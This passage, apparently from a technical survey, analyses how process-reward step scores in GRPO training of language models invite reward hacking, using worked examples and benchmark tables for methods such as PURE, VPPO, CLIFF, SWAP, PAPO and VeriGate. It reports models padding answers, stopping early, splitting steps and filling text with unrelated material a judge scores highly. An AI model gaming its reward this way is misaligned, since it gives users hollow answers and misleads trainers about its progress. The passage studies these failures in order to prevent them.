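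*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in imitation learning, even for a reward that can take either sign. Early in training, the rating network easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and agents commonly end the episode early. Clip could have a similar effect on a weak model, because most of the model's steps may score below $\eta$ at first.

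Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of leaving it at zero. Jena and colleagues object that this does not handle tasks that can end in several ways, only some of which count as success. Writing an answer is such a task, so the reward for ending has to depend on whether the answer is correct.

Gao and colleagues used an outcome reward, with a weight of 5 for a right answer. Suppose a solution needs ten more steps that would each score 0.4. With $\eta = 0.7$, these steps lower the total reward by 3, so finishing raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 60%. The original process-supervised formula has no outcome reward to offset this loss. Adding one doesn't help when every answer in a group fails, because they all get the same outcome reward. The answer that stops before its first low-scoring step then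 gets the highest reward.

Centering after Clip counteracts the pull. In the group of D, A and B, the mean is −0.143, and the normalized advantages become +0.85 for D, +1.36 for A and −2.21 for B. A overtakes D because subtracting the negative mean adds 0.143 to every step's reward before division. Padding steps get the same bonus, so centering encourages the model to pad as well as to finish.

### Choosing the threshold

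Gao and colleagues recommend a threshold at which most steps earn zero and only low-scoring steps lose reward, but their paper does not give the value they used. The next table shows how the totals change with $\eta$. Its last column gives the value of a padding step after centering in the group of A, B and A′, but before dividing by $\sigma$.

| $\eta$ | A | B | A′ | D | Padding step after centering |
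|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.10 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −1.35 | −0.90 | −0.05 | +0.20 |

A threshold of 0.2 is too low, because even B's steps at 0.3 are not penalized and the scores provide no training signal. At 0.95, every step lowers the total reward, so Clip becomes a length penalty and the model gets the most reward by stopping after one step. Centering then cancels Clip completely, because all scores lie below the threshold and Clip has only subtracted the same constant from each. A padding step is again worth its original 0.20.

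The best $\eta$ for this group is 0.5 if the steps scored 0.3 are wrong and those scored 0.6 are right. A team could score a sample of the model's own answers, have people mark each step as right or wrong, and set $\eta$ above the scores of most wrong steps and below those of most right ones. This is easier than setting a constant length penalty, which has to separate useful steps from useless ones.

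The right threshold also depends on how hard the problem is. Gao and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels, which mark a step as correct if at least one of eight completions from it succeeds. If the completer solves a problem 5% of the time from a sound step, the chance of that is only $1-0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. A perfectly calibrated PRM would score a step below 0.7 whenever the completer succeeds from it less than about 14% of the time. With $\eta = 0.7$, every such step would lose reward on the hard problems where a model most needs to keep working.

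PRM scores also shift as the model trains. Setting $\eta$ at the tenth percentile of recent scores, for example, would follow the shift, but it would penalize about a tenth of all steps even if every step were sound.

### Difference rewards in group-normalized training

No published experiment appears to have used Gao and colleagues' Clip or Delta inside process-supervised GRPO. The closest test of a difference reward is IGPO, a method for search agents from *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*. IGPO rewards each turn by how much it changes the probability of the correct answer, and pools these rewards with the outcome rewards before normalizing and summing.

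Chen and colleagues compared IGPO with outcome-supervised GRPO on three models and two types of question. IGPO scored 1.14 points lower on multi-step questions with a 4B model and 0.15 to 0.31 points higher in the other five comparisons. Pooling a difference reward therefore added very little here, though it did not ruin training. IGPO's largest and smallest advantages swung much more widely than GRPO's over 240 updates.

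Unlike Delta, IGPO measures progress from one turn to the next, but centering still affects the number of turns. When the pooled mean is positive, a search that leaves the probability unchanged gets a negative normalized reward, which discourages useless searches. However, Chen and colleagues note that the first search tends to bring the largest gain. A later search that helps a little can therefore also fall below the mean and get a negative reward.

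*CIGPO* (2026) uses a related reward for agents that read evidence over several turns, but normalizes it separately from the final reward. Its information gains average about 8 nats (natural-log units) and range from −17 to +29. If a group's average is 8, normalization gives a negative reward to a turn that gains nothing, as it should, but also to a turn that gains 4 nats.

Pooled normalization suits difference rewards better when the number of steps is fixed. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) trains image generators that turn noise into a picture over a series of steps. It rewards each step by the improvement in the picture's estimated score and normalizes these gains over all steps together. This preserves the larger gains of early steps, whereas normalizing each step separately would magnify noise in the late steps' rewards. If every picture takes the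 same number of steps, centering subtracts the same amount from each picture's total reward, so it cannot favor longer or shorter runs.

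## Replacing the sum of step scores

Clip and Delta change the individual step scores but still add them up. Other methods base an answer's reward on its worst step, its average step score or the position of its first mistake. One method keeps the sum but scores each step by whether the solution needed it rather than whether it is correct.

The sum can still ruin training with a widely used PRM. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) ran process-supervised GRPO, adapted from the original paper, with scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The model almost entirely stopped putting its final answer in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding an outcome reward did not help (4.0%). Stopping early and padding until the length limit would both leave out the box, so the result fits either exploit. When the same PRM supplied only a baseline for the outcome reward, training no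 longer rewarded the model for raising its PRM scores, and the model did as well as with outcome-supervised GRPO.

### The worst step

PURE, the method of Cheng and colleagues, makes an answer worth only as much as its worst step. If step $w$ of answer $i$ has the lowest score, the return of step $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases} \min(r_{ij},\dots,r_{iK_i}) & \text{if } j \le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } j > w.\end{cases}$$

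The worst step and all steps before it get the lowest score as their return, because the earlier steps led the model to the worst one. Later steps get a return of zero. The lowest score in answer A is 0.6, so a padding step added at the end gets a return of zero if it scores 0.9. If the padding step scores 0.5, it becomes the worst step and lowers the value of the whole answer.

Cheng and colleagues implement this by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the training code unchanged:

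$$r^*_{ij} = \frac{e^{-r_{ij}/T}}{\sum_l e^{-r_{il}/T}}\; r_{ij}.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step, and the sum of the new rewards from step $j$ onwards approaches $V_{ij}$. Training uses $T = 0.1$, which makes the total a weighted average that gives low scores much more weight.

This approximation gives padding a small reward. A step that scores 0.3 above the worst one still has $e^{-3}$, or about a twentieth, of the worst step's weight. One padding step scored 0.9 at the end of A receives a reward of 0.021, compared with 0.9 under the plain sum. But the reward can build up, because padding also takes weight away from the worst steps. A's total rises from 0.61 to 0.63 with three padding steps and to 0.75 with 39. Hiding a clear error this way is much harder. In B, whose worst steps score 0.3, it would take about 800 padding steps to move the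 total halfway from 0.3 to 0.9.

From the process return of every token in answer $i$, PURE subtracts the same baseline:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{(G-1)\,L_{\max}} \sum_{k \ne i}\; \sum_{t} V_{k,t},$$

where $V_{k,t}$ is the sum of the reweighted rewards from token $t$ of answer $k$ onwards and $L_{\max}$ is the length limit. This is a proper baseline, since it uses only the other answers and the program subtracts it once per token, however many steps remain.

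Because $L_{\max}$ was 8,192 tokens, the baseline was usually close to zero. An answer of 800 tokens with an average return of 0.5 contributes about 0.05 to the average. The sign of a token's process advantage therefore depends mostly on whether the worst step scored above or below zero. This suits the PRM in these experiments, which can give wrong steps negative scores. With a PRM that outputs probabilities, nearly every process advantage would be positive.

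### What the minimum achieved

Cheng and colleagues trained each of three models in three ways: with an answer checker alone, with the PRM alone, and with the PRM plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Answer checker | PRM | PRM and some checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
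| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on the PRM alone did about as well as training on checked answers. The 49.3% may be slightly too high, since the five scores listed for that run average 48.3%. Runs that used the PRM needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 test set.

The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because most of the lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The model scored 82.5% there, while both alternatives scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, it was at most a few points ahead and sometimes behind.

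The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they do not reflect later failures. With the PRM alone, using the minimum instead of the sum delayed the failure from update 25 to update 270 but did not prevent it.

Using the minimum still allows answers to exploit the reward by stopping early, because another step can never raise the lowest score. Answer D, which stops after a single step scored 0.9, is worth 0.9, while A is worth 0.6. In the earlier example with three planning steps and six solution steps, the full answer, which contains errors, totals −0.66 at $T = 0.1$. An answer with only the same three planning steps totals +0.79, as much as a complete solution with equally good steps would. Under the plain sum, the planning-only answer led by just 0.17.

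The minimum penalizes planning when the whole group goes on to make mistakes, because the planning steps then also receive the bad return. But once the model samples an answer that stops after planning, training strongly favors that answer. PURE eventually produced polite one-line replies, which are the extreme case of this exploit.

### The average step

An average gives an unfinished answer the same advantage over a harder, complete one, and it also leaves some reward for padding. PASS, the method of Wang, Tian and colleagues, turns the accumulated reward into what they call an "average-value-density score". In the simplest version of this idea, the first token of answer $i$ gets

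$$\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i}\frac{r_{ij}-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\bar r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The advantage no longer contains the factor $K_i$, so having many good steps does not by itself raise an answer's advantage. In the group of A, B and A′ (A with three padding steps scored 0.9), the first-token advantages become 0, −0.89 and +0.45. A′ still has the highest advantage, but its lead over A shrinks from 2.68 to 0.45.

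PASS also groups text with similar step values into chunks and gives everything in a chunk the same credit. This could reduce the reward from splitting a step, because pieces with equal scores would fall into one chunk. But padding that scores higher than the work before it would form a new chunk.

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, use an average in a simpler way. Their reward for a whole answer, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Save the Good Prefix*, is

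$$R_i = 0.8\,\bar r_i + 0.2\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then treats this number as it would an outcome reward.

An added step with score $s$ changes the reward by $0.8\,(s-\bar r_i)/(K_i+1)$. If A is right, its reward is 0.76, and one padding step scored 0.9 raises it to 0.80. Each further padding step with that score adds less, and the reward never reaches 0.92 because the average step score stays below 0.9. Despite this bound, group normalization can turn a small gain in reward into a strong incentive to pad. In a group containing only A and the copy with one padding step, the advantages are −1 and +1, although the rewards differ by only 0.04.

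The weights also give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one whenever the wrong answer's average step score is more than 0.25 higher. For example, a wrong answer made up of easy steps that each score 0.9 gets 0.72, while a right answer whose steps average 0.6 gets 0.68.

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with this reward, and all three averaged 1.4 to 3.1 points lower across eight benchmarks than with ordinary GRPO. They were comparing the reward with their own method and do not report its step counts, so the result gives little evidence about whether padding was the cause.

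Another reward tested, RTS, depends on the share of a wrong answer's steps that come before its first error. This share is an average of ones and zeros, so padding before the error raises it. If B's second step is its first error, the share is 1/3, and adding one padding step before the error makes it 2/4. RTS did worse than ordinary GRPO on the two base models and 0.2 points better on the instruction-tuned one.

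### Credit up to the first mistake

Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, uses the PRM only to find the first mistake in a wrong answer. It counts the first step that scores below 0.8 as the mistake. They reason that the first mistake has a definite location that people can check, but nobody can say whether a step deserves a score of 0.7 or 0.8.

The steps before the mistake form the good prefix. VPPO pays a reward $\alpha$ at the end of this prefix, or of a shortened version of it, and a reward of 1 at the end of a right answer. The return of token $t$ in answer $i$ is then

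$$V_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To get the advantage, VPPO averages these returns over the tokens of each answer, averages those averages over the group, and subtracts the group average once from every token's return. It does not divide by a standard deviation. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$.

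In a right answer, padding tokens and the end marker both have a return of 1, so training does not favor padding over stopping. In a wrong answer with a rewarded prefix, the total reward is also fixed, at $\alpha$, but padding can move it to a later step. If the model writes an error next, that step has a return of 0, whereas a harmless restatement written first has a return of $\alpha$. Delta had a similar fault, because its fixed total did not remove the reward for padding when the model chose its next step.

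The strength of this incentive depends on how hard the problem is. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the good prefix made up 34% of the steps. Suppose it also makes up 34% of the tokens, and VPPO rewards all of it. If half the group is right, the mean return is 0.585, so prefix tokens get −0.085 and tokens from the error onwards get −0.585. If the whole group is wrong, the mean is 0.17 and the two advantages are +0.33 and −0.17. Training then makes padding before an error more likely in absolute terms, which happens whenever fewer than about 40% of the answers are right. (For the instruction-tuned model, VPPO raises negative prefix advantages to zero.)

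### Step inflation in VPPO

When VPPO rewarded the whole good prefix, the number of steps grew rapidly. The prompt asks the model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the program relies on these labels. A long step that contains an error gets no reward, but if the model splits it, the correct pieces before the error count as part of the rewarded prefix. In one example, the model trained this way takes 26 steps to solve a problem about composed functions, while a model trained on shortened prefixes reaches the same result in four.

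VPPO shortens the rewarded prefix by cutting as many tokens from its end as there are in the question, so small steps added just before an error earn no reward. This greatly reduced the number of steps and raised the smaller base model's average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%, compared with 33.7% for ordinary GRPO. Cutting a fixed 200 tokens gave 34.9%, and cutting a tenth of the text gave 34.5%.

The cut only partly removes the incentive. If the question has 80 tokens, a 20-token padding step right before the error earns nothing, but it pushes 20 earlier tokens out of the unrewarded part. Padding placed more than 80 tokens before the error still has a return of $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the step labels and call for a more principled remedy.

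They also tested VPPO with the division by the standard deviation put back.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without dividing | VPPO with dividing | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.0% | 34.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.3% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

VPPO scores 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO without the division. With the division, its lead shrinks to 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and disappears on the other two models. On the 8B model, VPPO falls below even ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues explain that the spread between answers can become extremely small, which inflates the advantages, as it does with pooled step scores.

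The PRM does not have to be very accurate for this method to work. On wrong solutions from ProcessBench, it located the first error exactly in 63.2% of cases and placed it too late in 7.3%. The method rewards wrong steps only when the PRM places the first error too late. But these figures don't measure how the PRM scores useless steps, and if a PRM gives those steps 0.97, the prefix will include all of them.

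Liu and colleagues also prove that rewarding the prefix can greatly speed up learning on hard problems. In their model, reasoning is a tree with two choices at each of $H$ steps and a single right path. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $2^H/H$ when learning from outcomes alone, but roughly in proportion to $H$ when learning from prefixes. Every path in the tree has the same length, so the proof does not cover cases where the model can add steps.

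### Cliff and its conditions on length

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, divide answers at the same point but ask a language model, the teacher, to find the first mistake. The teacher solves the problem itself, and the program uses its judgments only if a checker accepts its solution. Let $A_+$ and $A_-$ be the advantages that ordinary GRPO gives to right and wrong answers. Cliff gives each token

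$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} A_+ - b & \text{in a right answer,}\\ \lambda A_+ - b & \text{before the first mistake in a wrong answer,}\\ A_- - b & \text{from the first mistake onwards.}\end{cases}$$

The offset $b$ makes the advantages average to zero over all tokens in the group. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much of the credit for a correct answer goes to the valid prefix.

Han and colleagues analyze when a model could gain by making the valid prefix longer. They consider groups where $b$ is positive, because the net push is then towards longer answers, and set two conditions:

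- **Right answers must stay ahead.** A wrong answer can never have a higher total advantage than a right one. It is enough that $\lambda$ is below the average length of right answers divided by the length limit, which was about 0.3 in their experiments.
- **A longer prefix must not pay.** Each added prefix token contributes $\lambda A_+ - b$ to the answer's total, so this must be zero or less, which means $\lambda \le b/A_+$. They observed $b \approx 0.05$, so $\lambda$ has to be very small.

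They therefore use $\lambda = 0$. They also treat any answer that hits the length limit as wrong from its first token. Otherwise the teacher might find no mistake in a long, unfinished answer and credit almost all of it.

With $\lambda = 0$, $b = 0.05$ and half the answers right, a padding token before the mistake gets −0.05, and each token from the mistake onwards gets −1.05. Padding therefore does not raise the answer's total, as the second condition requires. But when the model must choose between attempting a difficult step and padding, the penalty per token is 21 times as large for a failed attempt as for padding.

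The second condition can also fail at $\lambda = 0$ if $b$ is negative, which happens when right answers are much shorter than wrong ones. For example, if a group has one right answer of 200 tokens and one wrong answer of 800, with the mistake after 200 tokens, then $b = (200-600)/1000 = -0.4$, and every token in the valid prefix gets an advantage of +0.4. Adding 100 padding tokens to the prefix raises the wrong answer's total from −280 to about −273. The padding gets a positive advantage even though the group as a whole still pushes towards shorter answers, which is why Han and colleagues leave this case aside.

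Han and colleagues reply that the second condition is not essential. They argue that a longer valid prefix is hacking only if the added text is padding or repetition. If the added text is real reasoning that takes the model further before it fails, Cliff is meant to reward it. The teacher has to distinguish the two cases.

This is a fair answer in principle, but the teacher is not instructed to make that distinction. It is instructed to flag repetition and gibberish, and never to flag a step that is "merely unnecessary, verbose, or informal", so a restatement in new words counts as valid. The instruction makes sense for finding errors, since flagging every unnecessary sentence would penalize the real steps after it, but it also lets useless text avoid a penalty as easily as useful text.

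Training with different values of $\lambda$ gives the conditions partial support. These are the results on mathematics for a 4B model.

| Setting | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.68% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0$ | 65.66% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64.67% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, $\lambda = 1$ | 63.98% | 1,959 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the answers were 30% longer than at $\lambda = 0$ and less accurate, as the analysis predicts. At $\lambda = 0.5$, which also exceeds both limits, the answers were not longer than at $\lambda = 0$. The limits may be stricter than necessary, or 200 updates may be too few for the exploit to develop.

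Cliff had higher average accuracy than ordinary GRPO in all twelve comparisons, which covered two models, three teachers and two subjects. Using the teacher only to judge whole answers produced smaller gains in most of them, so dividing answers at the first mistake seems to matter. During training, the valid prefix grew to about half of each wrong answer within 50 updates and then stayed there. Han and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning. Padding would also lengthen the prefix, but if the model had learned to exploit padding, the prefix would probably have kept growing.

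### Penalizing steps that add nothing

All of these methods judge steps by correctness, which cannot distinguish a useful step from a harmless one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure usefulness instead. Their method, SWAP, checks after each step how probable the model finds the known correct answer $a^\star$:

$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^\star|}\log \pi(a^\star \mid \text{question and steps } 1,\dots,k),$$

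where $|a^\star|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The value before any reasoning is $\ell_0$. The step's progress reward is

$$\Delta_k = \max\Bigl(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Bigr),$$

so a step earns something only if it raises the probability above its previous best. A model cannot collect the same progress twice by expressing doubt and then recovering. The progress rewards of an answer add up to the highest $\ell_k$ minus $\ell_0$, however many steps it has.

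SWAP then penalizes length. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the median length of correct answers in its group is $L_{\text{med}}$, the total penalty is $P = (L-L_{\text{med}})/L_{\text{med}}$ when $L > L_{\text{med}}$ and zero otherwise. SWAP divides this penalty among the steps with weights proportional to $e^{-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau}$, so the steps with the smallest gains receive the largest shares. The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the shares are.

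For example, suppose a correct answer is twice the median length, so $P = 1$. One of its five steps has a gain of 1 and the others have a gain of 0. With $\tau = 1$, each useless step gets a reward of −0.23 and the useful one gets +0.92.

SWAP cuts the text into steps of about 350 tokens and allows at most 25 steps per answer. A model therefore cannot create a new step by adding a line break, as it can in the original method. Each step boundary moves to the next line break, so the model can still manipulate where steps end, but only slightly.

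SWAP normalizes these rewards over all steps in the group's right answers and sums them over later steps, as the original formula does. It then multiplies the sum by 0.3 and adds it to the outcome advantage, but only for right answers. The $(s-\mu)/\sigma$ rule therefore still applies, with better scores. If the mean reward is positive, a useless step scores below average and loses reward even without a length penalty.

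On easy questions, however, the mean reward can be negative. Suppose three right answers have 3, 3 and 6 steps, and each gains only 0.2 in total because the model was already likely to answer correctly at the start. The long answer has a penalty of 1, so the twelve rewards add up to −0.4 and average −0.033. A useless step in one of the short answers scores zero, which is above the mean, so it gets a small positive reward after normalization. This incentive to add useless steps is limited because the length penalty begins once an answer exceeds the median length.

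### How well the measure of progress works

SWAP raised a 1.5B reasoning model's accuracy on five benchmarks from 47.7% to 53.4% and cut its tokens per answer from 9,775 to 3,486. A 7B model's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, and its tokens per answer fell from 8,283 to 4,072.

Several versions of the 1.5B run show which parts mattered.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
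|---|---|---|
| Progress rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Length penalty shared equally among steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Length penalty shared by gain (SWAP) | 53.4% | 3,486 |
| Step rewards without the outcome reward | 45.4% | 4,004 |

Gain-based sharing, which penalizes low-gain steps more heavily than equal sharing does, removed another quarter of the text without lowering average accuracy. This suggests that much of the removed text was unnecessary. Without the outcome reward, the model became less accurate than it was before training.

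A step with a low gain can still be useful. Setting up notation may not make the answer more probable until the model uses the notation, and checking a result that is already right brings no gain. When Li and colleagues raised the weight on step rewards from 0.3 to above roughly 0.4, accuracy on the hardest benchmarks dropped sharply, and they conclude that training had begun to remove essential steps. A model could also state a guess in its first step and, if the guess is right, receive all the credit for progress at that step.

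*GRPO-VPS* (2026) uses a related measure but doesn't penalize length. It gives each segment of an answer the advantage $R_i - \text{mean}(R) + 1.2\,\Delta C$, where $\Delta C$ is the gain in the model's confidence in the correct answer. A useless segment has $\Delta C = 0$, which leaves only the outcome term $R_i - \text{mean}(R)$. That term is usually positive when the answer is right, so padding in a right answer gets the same credit as in ordinary GRPO.

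The following table compares the methods by what a correct but useless step earns.

| Method | What a correct but useless step earns |
|---|---|
| Original formula (Shao and colleagues) | $(s-\mu)/\sigma$, which is positive if it scores above the group's mean |
| PURE (Cheng and colleagues) | Nothing under an exact minimum if it comes after the worst step and scores higher; a small amount with the softmax weights |
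| Average score (PASS; Zou and colleagues) | A gain if it scores above the answer's own average, a loss if below |
| VPPO (Liu and colleagues) | No bonus in a right answer; a return of $\alpha$ in the rewarded prefix of a wrong one |
| Cliff (Han and colleagues) | No bonus in a right answer; $-b$ per token before the mistake in a wrong one |
| SWAP (Li and colleagues) | No progress reward, and a large share of the penalty if a right answer is longer than the median |
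| *GRPO-VPS* | Only the outcome advantage |

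## Tying step rewards to the final answer

SWAP gives progress rewards only to solutions with correct final answers, and VPPO looks for the first mistake only in solutions with wrong ones, so both need a program that checks the final answer. Other methods use the same check to limit when step scores count. Checking even a small share of answers can help a lot. PURE failed in every run without a checker but was stable once a tenth of its problems had checked answers.

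### One normalization or two

Wang's household-task experiments showed that when a program combines the outcome and a process score into one reward before normalizing it, the outcome can outweigh the process score in groups with some successes, while the process score can dominate in groups with none.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, normalize the two parts separately. A checker gives answer $i$ an outcome reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. A language model acting as judge reads the whole answer alongside a reference solution and gives the reasoning a score $q_i$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. If $C$ is the set of right answers in the group, a right answer gets the advantage

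$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} + \frac{q_i-\text{mean}_C(q)}{\text{std}_C(q)},$$

and a wrong answer gets only the first term. The second term is also zero if the group has fewer than two right answers.

In an example with a finer quality score, two answers are right, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two are wrong. The simplest way to merge the rewards is to multiply them.

| Answer | Outcome × quality | Advantage, one normalization | Advantage, PAPO |
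|---|---|---|---|
| Right, quality 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.11 | +2.00 |
| Right, quality 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.88 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The two right answers differ by only 0.23 with one normalization but by 2 with two, and they would still differ by 2 if their quality scores were 0.001 apart. Separate normalization therefore still magnifies tiny differences, because it divides by $\sigma$. The three-level scale protects PAPO from the worst of this, since two unequal scores always differ by at least 0.5. An occasional misjudgment can still do serious harm, because if the judge marks down one of eight equally good right answers, that answer gets −2.65.

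On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a 7B model reached 46.3% with outcome rewards, 46.7% with the product and 51.3% with PAPO. The product and PAPO agree on groups where every answer is right, because every $R_i$ is 1, so the product equals the quality score and normalizing it gives exactly PAPO's second term. Tan and colleagues partly blame the product's weak result on these groups, but PAPO's gain has to come from mixed groups, where the outcome outweighs the quality score. Normalizing quality separately but over all answers, with wrong ones scored 0, gave 49.6%, so the restriction to right answers accounts for the last 1.7 points.

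### Longer answers without a sum

Tan and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the judge's score alone. Accuracy on OlympiadBench rose to 44.0% in the first 300 updates. Then the answers grew longer and accuracy declined, and after update 600 it fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 updates. The answers eventually reached about 6,500 tokens, with accuracy near zero and the judge's score at its maximum of 1.0.

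The judge gives the whole answer a single score of at most 1, so this growth did not come from summing rewards over steps. The model had learned to fill space with text that the judge scored highly. In all three sampled answers to a hard number theory problem, the model began sensibly, worked for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, and then switched to the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, which it solved correctly.

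PAPO blocks that route because a wrong answer gets no reward from the judge. Extra text can still raise the judge's score for a right answer. Answers grew to about 4,600 tokens with PAPO, compared with at most about 1,700 with the product reward. Some of the added text was useful checking. On problems that both the PAPO model and the outcome-reward model solved, 47.7% of the PAPO model's answers contained an explicit verification step, compared with 22.7% of the outcome-reward model's.

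In a control experiment, the researchers tested what happens when the process score rewards length. They replaced the judge's score with the length of the answer and left the rest of the method unchanged.

| Second term of the advantage | Best accuracy | Accuracy at update 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Judge's score, right answers only (PAPO) | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Length, right answers only | 47.0% | 40.5% |
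| Length, all answers | 43.1% | 1.7% |

With a bad process score, comparing only correct answers reduced a severe drop in performance to a modest one, but the model still ended up worse than the one trained on outcomes alone. The experiment also makes it unlikely that length alone explains PAPO's gain.

### Centering among the wrong answers

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* does the reverse and centers the process scores of wrong answers only. Its process score $s_i$ is roughly the average step score, reduced where scores fluctuate within a short stretch of steps. The method adds $\lambda s_i$ to the outcome advantage of a right answer and $\lambda(s_i - m)$ to that of a wrong answer, where $m$ is the mean process score of the wrong answers in the group. In the paper's example, a fluent but wrong solution scores 0.736 while the group's wrong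 answers average 0.643, so its bonus shrinks to $0.093\lambda$.

The paper argues that this subtraction reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero. It does average to zero over all answers, but not over the wrong ones alone. There it adds up to $\nabla P(\text{wrong})$, the gradient of the probability of a wrong answer. With $m$ held fixed, the subtraction contributes

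$$-\lambda m\,\nabla P(\text{wrong}) = \lambda m\,\nabla P(\text{right}),$$

which is what an additional reward of $\lambda m$ for a right answer would contribute. As with $K_i\mu$ in the original formula, the amount subtracted depends on what the model wrote. Here the side effect is welcome, and it may be part of the reason the method works.

When every answer in a group is wrong, $m$ is the group's mean and only the process scores remain, so padding that raises an answer's average score also raises its advantage.

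### Step scores only where every answer fails

*VeriGate* uses the PRM only in those groups, and it sums step scores before normalizing them. It skips groups where every answer is right, since the model has already solved the problem.

The paper's ablations show how much the gate contributes. The table gives results for a 1.5B model. Its last column is the unweighted mean over the six benchmarks. The cruder of the two process rewards multiplies all of an answer's step scores together.

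| Reward | AMC | MATH-500 | Mean of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 15.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, all groups | 3.6% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, failed groups only | 25.3% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores, all groups | 7.2% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Summed step scores, failed groups only (*VeriGate*) | 27.7% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups matters far more than the method of combining step scores. Even multiplying the scores, which works very badly on its own, beats outcome rewards when the PRM is used only on failed groups.

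The reported gains of about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model are averages of relative gains, and small benchmarks dominate these averages. Mean accuracy rose by only 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, respectively. Most of the 12% comes from AIME, where the 7B model went from solving two of the 30 problems (6.67%) to three (10.00%).

The gate leaves the incentive to pad intact wherever it opens. Take a failed group with answer B (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and B′, which is B followed by three padding steps scored 0.9. The sums from each step onwards have a mean of 2.03 and a standard deviation of 1.26, which gives these advantages:

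| Step | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.42 | +1.72 |
| 2 (wrong) | −1.13 | +1.00 |
| 3 (wrong) | −1.37 | +0.77 |
| 4 (padding) | | +0.53 |
| 5 (padding) | | −0.18 |
| 6 (padding) | | −0.90 |

Training makes both wrong steps more likely when padding follows them, and after the third step it favors padding over stopping. The checker provides no signal within the group to counter this. Mixed groups would counter it only if padded answers were wrong more often than unpadded ones. Failed groups are common, especially on hard problems.

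Some evidence suggests the damage was limited in practice. On hard problems where the checker's average reward stayed below 0.02, answers from the gated method averaged 0.20 under the PRM used in training and 0.14 under a different PRM. Answers from the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 and 0.03, which suggests that the model had adapted to weaknesses in the training PRM. But the 1.5B model could write at most 512 tokens per answer, which left little room for padding, and the paper gives no step counts for the gated model. It does report that after training on the product, wrong answers with high PRM scores tended to have more words and steps than wrong answers with low scores. An extra step can never raise a product of scores between 0 and 1, so here too the extra length came from the PRM's tendency to score longer answers higher.

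Another ablation removed the gate and added $\lambda R_i$ to every step's score, with $\lambda$ up to 1. Increasing $\lambda$ brought no consistent improvement. If the program then sums over later steps, this term adds $\lambda K_i$ to the reward for a right answer with $K_i$ steps, so even a perfectly reliable check would reward extra steps. To avoid this, the outcome reward has to be added only once per answer.

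### Marking down right answers

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* introduces PS-GRPO, in which the PRM can lower the reward of a right answer but never raise that of a wrong one. The paper's two earlier runs, which used the step scores directly, had disappointing results. The PRM nevertheless remained good at picking the best answer and detecting errors during training, so PS-GRPO uses only the PRM's relative judgments.

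They look for a sharp drop between neighboring steps, measured as

$$\frac{r_{ij}-r_{i,j+1}}{r_{ij}}.$$

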